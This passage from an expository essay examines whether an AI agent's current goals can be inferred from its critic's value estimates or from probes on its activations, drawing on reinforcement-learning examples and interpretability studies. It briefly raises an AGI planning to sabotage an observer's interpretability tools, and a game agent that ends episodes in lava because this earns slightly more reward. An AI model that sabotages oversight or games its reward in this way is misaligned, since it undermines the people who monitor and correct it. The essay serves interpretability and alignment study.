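# Stale critic values and the inference of an AI agent's current goals

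## Critics, actors and the proposal to read goals from values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions lead to more reward. Many such agents contain a critic, a learned component that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. People tend to think of an agent's goals as the situations it values, so some researchers have proposed inferring an AI agent's goals from its critic's estimates.

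Designers might reward a warehouse robot for months for bringing parcels to loading bay 3, so that its critic gives a high score to any situation in which the robot stands at that bay with a parcel. The trucks then move to bay 5, and the robot's software receives the new schedule. When an engineer feeds the critic a camera image from bay 3, it still returns a high number. That number is an estimate of reward, but the engineer wants to know about the robot's goal, including whether it would still take a parcel to bay 3 and whether it would look for another route if someone closed the usual corridor. Explaining how much the estimate and the goal can differ requires some technical concepts.

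### Reward, actor, critic and planner

Reward is the number that a training process (or, in an animal, an innate drive) assigns to what happens, and that the agent learns to increase. Suppose the robot gets 10 for each parcel it delivers and 0 for everything else. The actor, also called the policy, selects the agent's actions by assigning a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The critic, which doesn't select actions, takes in a situation and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come.

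Reward "still to come" is usually discounted, which means multiplying it by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next action, 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 a step after that. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that training for language models commonly sets γ to 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value.

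The quantity that a critic tries to estimate is the value function:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation the agent starts from, r₀ is the reward for its next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts at s and acts on its own policy. V(s) therefore measures how much reward this agent would collect from s onward if it kept behaving as it does, which is why *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses the term "policy-conditioned value". If the robot reliably drops its parcels at the door of bay 3, then V at the door is low, even if a more careful robot would get a lot of reward from there.

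Some agents also have a planner, which uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of actions and evaluates them before the agent chooses. Planners rarely search to the end of a task. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches some moves ahead and then relies on a learned value for the position it has reached. A critic therefore has two different uses, which are to provide a standard for judging the actor's choices during training and to score predicted outcomes in a planner while the agent is still deciding. An agent may use its critic for only one of these.

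### How a critic learns its values

A designer could let the agent finish each task, add up the rewards and correct the critic afterwards. Temporal-difference learning starts sooner, by comparing each estimate with the next one. After every step it applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this rule, s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s) is the old estimate, and r + γV(s′) is a newer one that replaces one step of prediction with the reward actually received. The bracket contains the difference between them, which is the error. It is positive when things went better than the old estimate and negative when they went worse. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the critic corrects at once, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old V(s).

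Suppose the robot goes from a shelf through a corridor to the door of bay 3, where it hands over the parcel and the trip ends. All three values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip only the door's value changes, from 0 to 5, because the robot receives a reward only there. On the second trip the corridor's value rises to 2.25 (half of 0.9 times 5) and the door's to 7.5. The shelf's value stays at 0 until the third trip, when it rises to about 1. After many trips the values settle at 10 for the door, 9 for the corridor and 8.1 for the shelf.

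The shelf ends up with a value of 8.1 although nothing rewarding ever happens there. That value propagated back from the door, and one cannot tell from the number that a parcel or a bay was the source. Learning it also required the agent to make the trips. In a simple table of values, the rule changes V(s) only when the agent passes through s, but in a neural network an update also shifts the values of situations that resemble s.

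The same error can train the actor. Training makes the action just taken more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. Modern AI uses critics mostly for this purpose, because judging an action against an estimate gives a less noisy signal than judging it by raw reward.

### The proposal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn by the same principles as the human brain. In his account, a "thought generator", which roughly combines an actor and a world model, builds thoughts from learned concepts. A thought can be a plan, a memory or something the agent is looking at. A large set of "thought assessors" grades each thought. Each assessor has learned to forecast one signal, such as a sweet taste on the tongue or the onset of tears. The assessor closest to a critic forecasts valence,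 Byrnes's word for whether the thought is good or bad overall. A hardwired "steering subsystem" receives these forecasts, combines them with its own information about pain, hunger and similar states, and can overrule the valence forecast. Thoughts that are rated well in the end persist and drive action, and the agent drops the rest.

Concepts acquire value in this scheme through a crude process that, to a first approximation, credits whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. Someone who enjoys a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, comes to attach positive valence to the idea of eating it, and plans that contain the idea then become more appealing. Byrnes suggests, as a simple model, that the valence of a composite thought is something like a weighted average of the valences of its parts. A moon poster therefore has some of the moon's appeal for a person who has come to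 adore the moon.

Even if values attach to concepts in this way, Byrnes didn't think a single number would be enough to show an observer how much an agent cares about a concept. In his 2021 post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he calls the value of a thought "entirely useless for interpretability", the effort to understand what goes on inside a trained system. For example, if an observer sees an AGI thinking about its own thinking, that thought has a high value whether it is part of a plan to sabotage the observer's tools or a harmless improvement in how the system reasons.

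His remedy is to stop adding things up so early. Reward in a complicated agent would probably be a sum of parts, for example one part for satisfying curiosity, one for following yesterday's instruction and one for following last week's. The critic can learn a separate value for each part, using the same temporal-difference rule on each, and combine them only when the agent has to compare options:

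V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + w₃V₃(s) + …

With all the weights w at 1, the agent behaves as it would with a single critic, and Byrnes guesses that the extra computation would be a few percent. But the observer can now see which part of the reward a thought's value comes from, even when many intermediate steps separate the two. An engineer can also set w₂ to zero, which removes the second part from every later evaluation at once, whereas a change to the reward itself would take many episodes to spread through the learned values. Byrnes accepts that the actor's habits would still lag behind, so the agent might keep doing some of the old things without thinking, but argues that the dangerous behavior of an AGI would involve new plans, which the critic would have to evaluate.

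Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain's decision-making, is more hopeful about critics. He suggests that human preferences may largely be the output of a critic, which would make the everyday and technical senses of "value" nearly the same. His evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When a red light comes on exactly three seconds before each food pellet, a hungry mouse gradually develops a dopamine response to the light, and its response to the pellet fades. If a pellet follows the light only half the time, the response to the light is roughly half as large. The bracket in the temporal-difference rule would behave similarly. Herd extrapolates to abstractions, so that a person who values freedom would have a critic that responds to the concept of freedom. He grants that the good data come from animals making short and easy predictions.

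Herd therefore hopes that developers could read the critic's output as a measure, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the system will pursue whatever it is considering. They could also edit the critic by prompting a half-trained AGI to think about human flourishing, for example, and strengthening the connections to the critic from the concepts active at that moment. Herd thinks this would work better than rewarding good behavior and guessing at what has formed inside the system. Byrnes has described a very similar edit. He presents it as the least bad plan he knows of, but declines to predict that it would work.

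Byrnes calls reading the assessors "ersatz interpretability" because they cover only a fixed list of questions chosen beforehand. He says that whether anyone could trust the answers from a very powerful system is essentially the problem of inner alignment, which means getting an agent's learned values to match the reward its designers wrote. He also worries about finding the right concept. Neurons that fire when a character in a video says "human flourishing" may encode human flourishing, or just somebody saying the words. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* cautions against relying on interpretability more generally. The most awkward problem he raises for reading values is that a brain-like AGI would keep learning as it ran. Engineers would have to keep pausing it to look again, while a less careful competitor let its own system run.

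Herd concedes some of the same points. Someone would still have to decode or evoke the representations that feed the critic and decide what the system ought to want, and the system's values might shift once it was beyond anyone's control. His case also depends on the critic governing what the agent does when it plans and, over time, the habits it forms. He allows that when people act out of habit, the critic may not be involved until the action is over. Byrnes's steering subsystem adds a further complication. In his scheme, the critic's forecast is a guess that other circuitry can replace, so someone reading only the forecast would miss the replacement.

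### Which present systems have a critic

Byrnes and Herd both write about agents that don't exist yet, but critics are already common in simulated robotics and physical control. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, to control a flexible beam. Its actor and critic are small neural networks, each with two layers of 64 units, and they share no parameters.

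Early training of language models on human feedback mostly used PPO, which has a critic. A later method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has none. In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average, which replaces the critic's estimate. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The standard version then rescales these differences. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did well with GRPO. They wanted to save memory and simplify training, and the critics' value estimates were poor.

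Critics have been coming back into use in 2026, mainly because agents now work on long tasks and each attempt takes a lot of computing time. In one comparison by Wei and colleagues, models learned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. The two methods tied at 2,048 attempts per update, so PPO's advantage applies when attempts are limited. *T1* (2026) describes another terminal agent, whose critic is a full second copy of the language model with the word-predicting output replaced by one that produces a single number. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, present a critic-based method used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They update the critic twice for each update of the actor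 because they found one update too few for it to track a fast-changing policy. These examples all come from openly documented training, so they don't show what closed laboratories do.

Qi and colleagues point out, however, that a language model's critic is used only during training, and that developers discard it afterwards. They take advantage of this by showing the critic things the actor never sees, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem or the rubric for grading a response. Wei and colleagues likewise gave the critic of their terminal agents the hidden tests that decide the reward. To read such a model's goals, an observer would need somebody to have saved the critic, whose values would partly reflect information the model lacked. Herd's proposal also requires the model to use these values when it chooses what to do, which the deployed model doesn't do.

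Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained a probe, a linear regression, to predict a model's expected reward on a prompt from the model's internal activations and its uncertainty about each word. They checked the predictions against the average reward over eight attempts at prompts the probe had not seen. Across four models and tasks that included mathematics, coding and tool use, the probe was about as accurate as a separate critic the size of the model, and often more so. These networks evidently contain information about value even without a trained critic. But the probe recovers something close to the chance that the model will get the answer right. A model can be very likely to solve a problem without being disposed to seek such problems out, and an accurate probe doesn't show that any part of the model uses the predicted quantity.

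An observer can often obtain a learned value from a critic or a probe. To infer a goal from it, the observer must also assume that the agent would now work toward what it has learned to value. This assumption has some support in an agent that plans by consulting its critic, because a high value there helps determine which plan the agent chooses. But the temporal-difference rule builds values from past rewards, so a value can be out of date if the world or the agent has since changed. The warehouse critic will keep assigning bay 3 a value of 10 until enough unrewarded trips, or some other form of retraining, lower it. By then, the robot may have been driving to bay 5 for a week because its planner has the new schedule.

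## How a value readout is taken and what the number measures

An engineer can take a value readout for bay 3 in three ways, each of which measures something different. She can feed the critic a camera image from the bay and record the output. She can feed it two images that differ in one feature, such as whether the robot is holding a parcel, and subtract one output from the other, which gives a contrast readout. If the agent has no critic, or its developers have discarded the critic, she can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a value from the agent's internal activations.

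### Raw output and contrasts

Raw output is the hardest to interpret, because it adds up all the reward the critic expects from the situation onward. Suppose the robot keeps working after each delivery, delivers a parcel every four steps, and has a shift long enough that its end barely affects the value. With γ at 0.9, the value at the door of bay 3 with a parcel is 10 for this delivery, 6.6 for the next, 4.3 for the one after that and so on, for a total of about 29. With the last parcel of the shift, the value at the same door is only 10, because no more deliveries follow. A fire extinguisher beside the door contributes nothing to the 29, but nobody could tell that from the image and the number alone.

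A contrast removes whatever the two situations have in common. If the engineer deletes the parcel from the robot's gripper early in the shift, the robot needs four steps to fetch and deliver another, so the value drops from 29 to about 19. On the last parcel, the same edit lowers the value from 10 to 0. Both drops are about 10, the reward for a delivery.

The result still depends on what the engineer replaces the removed object with. If she moves the parcel to the floor beside the robot instead of deleting it, the robot needs only one extra step to pick it up. The value falls to about 26, and the contrast is 3. An edit can also produce a scene unlike anything in training, in which case the critic's output is an extrapolation.

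### A critic in the game Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) took thousands of contrast readouts from an agent they had trained with PPO to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to keep itself fed. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of the game's 22 achievements in an episode, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. The researchers froze the networks after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. Because the agent receives each scene as a list of symbols, they could change a single entry, such as a pickaxe in the inventory, without changing anything else.

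For each test, the researchers used the rules of the game to work out which version of a scene should have the highest value. The expected-ordering score is the share of scenes in which the critic's outputs fit that ordering. The score doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between values, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 1.

The agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. A critic that had merely associated diamonds with reward would give a higher value whenever one came into view. Naderi and colleagues took scenes in which the agent faced a diamond, carried the pickaxe and was about to mine its first diamond of the episode. They excluded 21 scenes in which the agent also had the materials to make a new pickaxe, because losing the old one would have mattered little, and kept 3,483. They made four versions of each scene, with and without the pickaxe, and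 with either the diamond or plain stone. The critic gave the version with both diamond and pickaxe the highest value in 95.61% of scenes, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. The same test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave 87.67%. In 99.31% of the scenes with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, the critic gave a higher value than with an unripe one.

The critic's output evidently depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe, but this is limited evidence about the actor. All 3,483 scenes come from moments when the actor was about to mine the diamond anyway, so we can't tell from them how far it would go to reach one. It collected a diamond in only 35.0% of all recorded episodes. The tests score only the critic's outputs in the edited scenes, although the same edits could have been used to test the actor's choices. Naderi and colleagues also point out that stone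 isn't a neutral replacement, because the agent can mine that too.

When the researchers started from an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the critic's output generally fell. They then swapped the inventories between two scenes from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths. In 89.06% of the 10,000 episodes, the late inventory gave a lower value than the early one in both scenes. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and each achievement is rewarded only once, so a full inventory is good evidence that most of the reward has already been collected.

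The agent made a stone pickaxe in practically every episode, although these contrasts, read as a list of likes and dislikes, would suggest that it avoids pickaxes. The critic's output can correctly fall when the agent makes a pickaxe, because it covers only the reward still to come, and the agent has just received the reward for the pickaxe. Comparing only the values before and after therefore leaves that reward out. Suppose the value is 10 before the agent makes the pickaxe and 9.2 afterward. With a reward of 1 and this agent's γ of 0.99, the temporal-difference error is 1 + 0.99 × 9.2 − 10, or about 0.1. Because the error is positive, training makes the action more likely even though it leads to a situation with a lower value.

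Naderi and colleagues used another set of edits to test whether the value of water depends on the agent's condition. They took 9,473 scenes with water in view, each from five steps before the agent's water level rose. They replaced the water with grass and measured how far the value dropped with the agent's health at 2 or 9 (the maximum) and its internal water at 0 or 9. The drop should be largest when the agent is both badly hurt and out of water, and it was in 82.25% of scenes. The corresponding figure for cows, which the agent eats, was 83.24%. Most of the failures involved health. At low health, the drop was larger for a thirsty agent than for a sated one in 98.47% of scenes, but for a thirsty agent, it was larger at low health than at full health in only 85.63%.

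The critic's value for water changes as soon as the agent's thirst does, with no new learning, because thirst is one of the critic's inputs and varied throughout training. The warehouse critic has no input for the truck schedule. These edits didn't test whether the Crafter actor would also take a longer detour to water when thirsty.

The study comes closest to comparing critic and actor late in the episode. In one episode that the researchers plot step by step, the critic's raw output starts high and falls as the agent unlocks achievements. By step 300 the agent has almost all of them, and the value is very low until the agent finds a diamond at step 610. 69.0% of episodes ended when the agent walked into lava, although someone who saw only the later values might think it had nothing left to pursue.

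Its reward explains why this could be advantageous. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, while dying of hunger or thirst loses the agent 0.1 reward for each point of health. Even losing a point and regaining it is a small net loss, because later rewards count for less. If the agent regains the point 20 steps after losing it, the net reward is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.02. An agent that has collected everything within its reach therefore gets slightly more reward by ending the episode. Naderi and colleagues call situations with negative values "depressed states", but the arithmetic is enough to explain them without assuming the agent has a mood.

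The critic's outputs mostly fit this account. Just before the agent entered the lava, the value was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. In PPO the actor selects actions, so the critic's negative value didn't cause the agent to enter the lava, though the same training shaped both critic and actor. The other 28% of cases may include plain accidents. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending episodes this way and got better at collecting diamonds. This result doesn't show how many of the original deaths were accidents, because a penalty would also teach an agent to be more careful around lava. Still, the agent's behavior could be very definite when the raw value was close to zero, and the difference in value between carrying on and ending the episode may have been a few hundredths of a point.

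All of this comes from one game, and the researchers trained both agents from the same random seed.

### Probes for success in language models

Few language models come with a critic that an observer could query, so researchers train probes on the models' activations. What a probe measures depends on its labels, the numbers it learns to predict. Choi and colleagues, for instance, used rewards as labels, so their probe measured the chance of success.

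Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for where a language model holds information about its likely success. They trained a small network, or probe, on the activations of one layer at a time. It learned by temporal differences, much as a critic does, with a reward of 1 if the model's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. With less than 1% of the inputs left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons". Predictions at that point were only moderately good, but they improved as the model answered. By the end of the answer, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scored higher than a randomly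 chosen wrong one was usually above 80%.

Xu and colleagues also switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by setting them to zero, then gave the model a standard set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons in one of those four layers hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

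The model may consult a value estimate while it reasons, but Xu and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary. They give this caution because the neurons they selected may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons might break a model for reasons unrelated to value. Even if the model does consult an estimate, "value" here again means the chance of a correct answer, not a tendency to seek such questions out.

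In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) show that this kind of value can be very different from a preference. They gave the model Qwen3-8B conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, and compared its activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The average difference gave them a direction in activation space. They then used steering, which means adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering toward high value made the model more confident in its work and less likely to go back and correct itself, and steering toward low value did the opposite.

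Jiang and colleagues next trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word whenever it appeared in a list. Afterward, the axis gave that word the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, but in most trials it still gave some other word a higher value. Using steering to raise the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis seems to measure how confident the model is in what it is currently doing. An observer who used it to rank the model's goals would often get the order wrong.

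### Valence axes and whether they motivate anything

Some researchers have looked for something closer to liking and disliking, which psychologists call valence. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of conversation transcripts, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. From the answers they derived a score for each kind of conversation, with a zero point separating good from bad. Positive personal reflection scored 2.30, coding 0.70 and tedious tasks −0.33. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored lowest, at −1.63. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted the choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% of a statistical model fitted to the choices.

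Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, derived vectors from reward instead of self-report. They trained language models to walk through a text maze where stepping on one emoji earned a reward and stepping on another incurred a penalty, and they chose emojis with no pleasant or unpleasant associations. The activations on rewarded and punished paths gave them two vectors that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests and interrupt sound reasoning with loops of self-doubt.

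The same vectors had these effects on models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues infer that the axis already existed and that reinforcement learning attached the maze's outcomes to it. They interpret the axis as tracking whether things are going well or badly for the model, given what it is trying to achieve. If so, a reading on the axis would indicate that something is going well, but not what the goal is.

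In *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams examines these two studies and a third on emotion concepts. He accepts that they found internal states that vary systematically with the model's circumstances and affect its output, but objects that the motivational role of these states is largely untested. Pleasure moves an animal to continue what it is doing or to seek it again, and displeasure moves it to stop or get away. A change in tone, confidence or willingness to comply isn't clearly evidence of either kind of motivation. A chess player can track how a game is going without feeling much about it, and a model might track its own progress in the same way. The objection applies to goals as much as to feelings, since a state that doesn't move the agent toward anything is poor evidence of what the agent pursues.

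Ren and colleagues came closest to testing motivation when they gave models a command that ends the conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. But Williams notes that this correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. He suggests that a model may instead have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which would lead it both to end those conversations and to say that they made it unhappy. Nobody steered along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then end a conversation it would otherwise have continued. The models also had no command for getting more of a conversation that scored well.

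Williams proposes giving a model several buttons that directly raise or lower its activation on a supposed valence axis, without telling it which does what, and watching which ones it presses again. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) suggests the more general test of whether the state predicts behavior outside the setting that produced it. A value readout meant to reveal goals should pass that test too.

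Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a probe's direction can influence choice, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, and computed a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task prompt. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

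In Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Depending on the sign and strength of this steering, the chance that the model chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. Williams regards this as the strongest evidence so far of an internal value scale that drives choice. But he also reports that, in the same study, steering had no effect in the larger Qwen model, and removing the direction left ordinary choices essentially unchanged. The direction is probably one part of how Gemma chooses, and other parts can produce the same choices without it.

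### Outdated probes

A linear probe computes its readout as

readout = w · h + b

In the probe, h is the list of the agent's activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The network computes h anew for every situation, but w and b stay fixed after training. A critic's readout can be out of date because the critic itself is out of date. A probe adds a second source of error, because its weights can still reflect old labels even when the activations follow the present context.

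When Gilg and colleagues put "you adore cheese" in the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose in line with the model's choices, although nobody had retrained the probe. They also prompted Gemma to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones under the default assistant character, but it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher under the evil one. The probe's weights were the same in both cases, and its scores changed because the activations changed with the character.

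The probe trained on the assistant only partly picked up the evil character's preferences. The evil character's measured utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at +0.24, which is better than assuming that the assistant's preferences still held, but far below the 0.87 it achieved for the assistant. Across seven characters, Gilg and colleagues found that probes' predictions leaned toward the preferences of the character whose labels they were trained on.

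For example, suppose the warehouse robot has one activation, h₁, that is 1 when it is at bay 3 and 0 elsewhere, and another, h₂, that is 1 when it is at whichever bay the current schedule names. While the trucks were at bay 3, the two activations always matched. An engineer who trained a probe in those months, with a label of 10 for the robot's preferred bay and 0 for everywhere else, had no data that could distinguish them. Ridge regression, the method that Gilg and colleagues used, penalizes large weights, so it would give each activation a weight of about 5.

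Then the trucks move to bay 5, and the robot's planner receives the new schedule. At bay 3, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the readout is 5. At bay 5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, and the readout is again 5. The equal readouts imply that the robot is indifferent between the two bays, but it drives to bay 5 every time. The robot's activations correctly encode its preference for bay 5, and only the probe's weights are out of date.

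The engineer can repair the probe without changing the robot. If she adds labels from the new period to the old ones, the weight on h₁ falls to about 0 and the weight on h₂ rises to about 10. But the new labels must come from the robot's present choices. Suppose the robot had never received the new schedule, and she labeled each bay by the reward now available there. The probe could learn from h₁ alone that bay 3 is worth 0 and the other bays might be worth more. Its scores would match the new rewards, while the robot kept driving to bay 3.

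## What it means to say an agent would now pursue something

A robot that drives to bay 3 every day may be trying to get there, or it may only be repeating a routine. An agent's "goal" can mean its routine, the outcome it would work toward by a new route, the plan its planner scores highest, or the aim it would state if asked. These usually agree, so people don't have to distinguish them in everyday talk. Anyone inferring a goal from a value readout does have to distinguish them, because a high value could fit one and not the others.

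### Four things people call a goal

At a press conference on COVID-19, the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte told people not to shake hands, then welcomed a medical expert on stage and shook his hand. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* to illustrate how a habit can persist against a person's own intention. If the expert had been standing behind a barrier, Rutte would presumably not have climbed over it to shake his hand.

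Smokers are a harder case. About 70% say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten manage it each year (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*). Habit may explain a lot of this. But a smoker who finds his usual shop closed and looks for another is working toward a cigarette, not only repeating a habit, whatever he says about quitting. If he also signs up for a course to help him stop, he is working toward two conflicting outcomes.

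An agent's behavior can also differ from the plan its planner scores highest. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of people whose usual road to work is under construction. Sometimes they plan a new route, and sometimes they follow the old one anyway. A driver could work out that the detour is faster and still turn onto the old road while thinking about something else. In that case, the highest-scoring plan didn't control the turn.

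Of the four definitions, the most useful for interpreting a readout is that an agent's current goal is an outcome it would now work toward, even by unfamiliar routes, given what it now knows. So if nobody has told the warehouse robot that the trucks have moved, and it takes a detour to reach bay 3, then delivering to bay 3 is its current goal, even though the trip is pointless.

Changing the route helps show whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or repeating the movements that used to produce it. A robot that always turns left at the shelf may only have learned to turn left, but that wouldn't explain why it would turn right if the way to bay 3 were now to the right. Psychologists make a similar distinction. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe goal-directed behavior as sensitive to the animal's motivational state,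 to future outcomes and to whether the action still leads to them. The definition also applies to agents that have no planner or can't speak, and it covers the new plans that Byrnes considers the main danger from an AGI. An agent's stated aim is weaker evidence, since developers can train what a system says about itself without changing what it does.

The best objection is that this definition confuses wanting something with being able to get it. Suppose the robot has learned only one corridor and stops when someone closes it. By the definition, delivering to bay 3 isn't its current goal, but a person stuck behind a locked door may still badly want to get through. An engineer can partly answer this by checking whether the robot takes the same detour for anything else. If it uses a side corridor to reach its charger but not to reach bay 3, inability doesn't explain why it stopped. If it never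 takes a detour for anything, the definition implies that it has routines and no current goals. That seems acceptable, provided nobody concludes that the robot is harmless, because a routine can do a lot of damage in the situations that trigger it.

### What the critic contributes in four designs

Whether a critic's value is evidence of a current goal depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose an engineer changes the critic's value for the door of bay 3 from 10 to 0. The effect on the robot's next trip would differ greatly between designs.

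The edit would have no effect on an agent whose actor runs alone after training. The engineer could delete the critic, as developers of language models normally do. Sripada (2026) makes the general point in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that actor-critic methods use value only during learning. The edit would matter only if the robot were still learning. With the corridor's value at 9, the step from the corridor to the door would produce an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9, or −9, and training would make that step less likely. A successful delivery would then produce an error of +10 and begin to restore the old value.

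The numbers inside such an actor are not values either. Sripada discusses an agent that learns to choose each move in rock, paper, scissors a third of the time. Hayden and Niv, two critics of value-based theories, argue that these probabilities are recommendations for how to act and do not show what a move is worth. Mice may sometimes learn in a similar way. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a model that directly adjusted behavior fit the learning of nine mice better than one that first learned values.

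Other agents simply pick the action with the highest learned value. They need a value for each action, written Q(s, a), because V(s) rates a situation without indicating which action leads to a better one. Q-learning, a popular method of this kind, updates the value of the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the next situation. Here the learned value controls choice, but only locally. Suppose driving on from the corridor has a value of 9 and handing over the parcel at the door has a value of 10. If the engineer sets the handover's value to 0, the robot still drives on when it is next in the corridor, because it stores the 9 separately. It has learned only that driving on is good, and the 9 contains no reference to bay 3. If someone closes the corridor, the robot takes the remaining action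 with the highest value, wherever that leads.

A planner can use the critic to score the end of each imagined plan. If it looks n steps ahead, the score is

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where the rewards are now predictions and sₙ is the situation in which the imagined plan stops. Planners have to stop somewhere because, as Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, point out, the number of possible action sequences soon exceeds what an agent has time to evaluate.

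How much the critic matters depends on how far ahead the planner searches. Suppose the robot is at the shelf, two steps from either bay door, and its planner's world model contains the new schedule. The critic still gives the door of bay 3 a value of 10, and it gives the door of bay 5 a value of 0 because it has never learned one for it. If the planner searches two steps ahead, bay 3 scores 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, and bay 5 scores 0, so the robot drives to bay 3 despite the new schedule. If the planner searches one step further, the plan includes the handover, for which it predicts a reward of 0 at bay 3 and 10 at bay 5. Bay 3 then scores 0 and bay 5 scores 8.1, so the robot drives to bay 5.

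The engineer's edit would change the route chosen by the two-step planner but not the three-step planner. For the two-step planner, the critic's value comes close to revealing a current goal, because it raises the score of any route that ends at the door, including routes the robot has never taken. A value can become part of what an agent wants in this way even after the original reason for it is gone. *On the origin of the reward function* argues that something similar happens in animals, which first learn a cached value for a neutral signal that comes with food and then treat the signal as rewarding in itself when they make decisions.

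In a brain-like agent of the kind Byrnes describes, the critic helps accept or reject each thought, so lowering the value of bay 3 would make the agent more likely to drop any plan that included it. But the steering subsystem can overrule the critic, and the critic can grade only the thoughts that come up. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a similar model by O'Reilly and coworkers, in which one component proposes an action, another predicts its outcome and how valuable that outcome would be given current goals, and a third accepts or rejects the proposal. When the agent has to be quick, it tends to accept the first proposal, which favors habits. Such a critic could have an accurate value for an outcome that the agent never considers.

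### The argument from training

Even if an actor no longer consults the critic, someone might say that the critic's values are still the agent's goals because the critic trained the actor. Herd comes close to this in the comments under his post, where he says that the critic is in charge apart from errors of generalization. The argument has three steps:

1. During training, the critic's estimates determined which actions became more likely.
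2. The actor therefore came to choose whatever the critic values.
3. The actor would do the same in new situations, so the critic's values show what the agent would now work toward.

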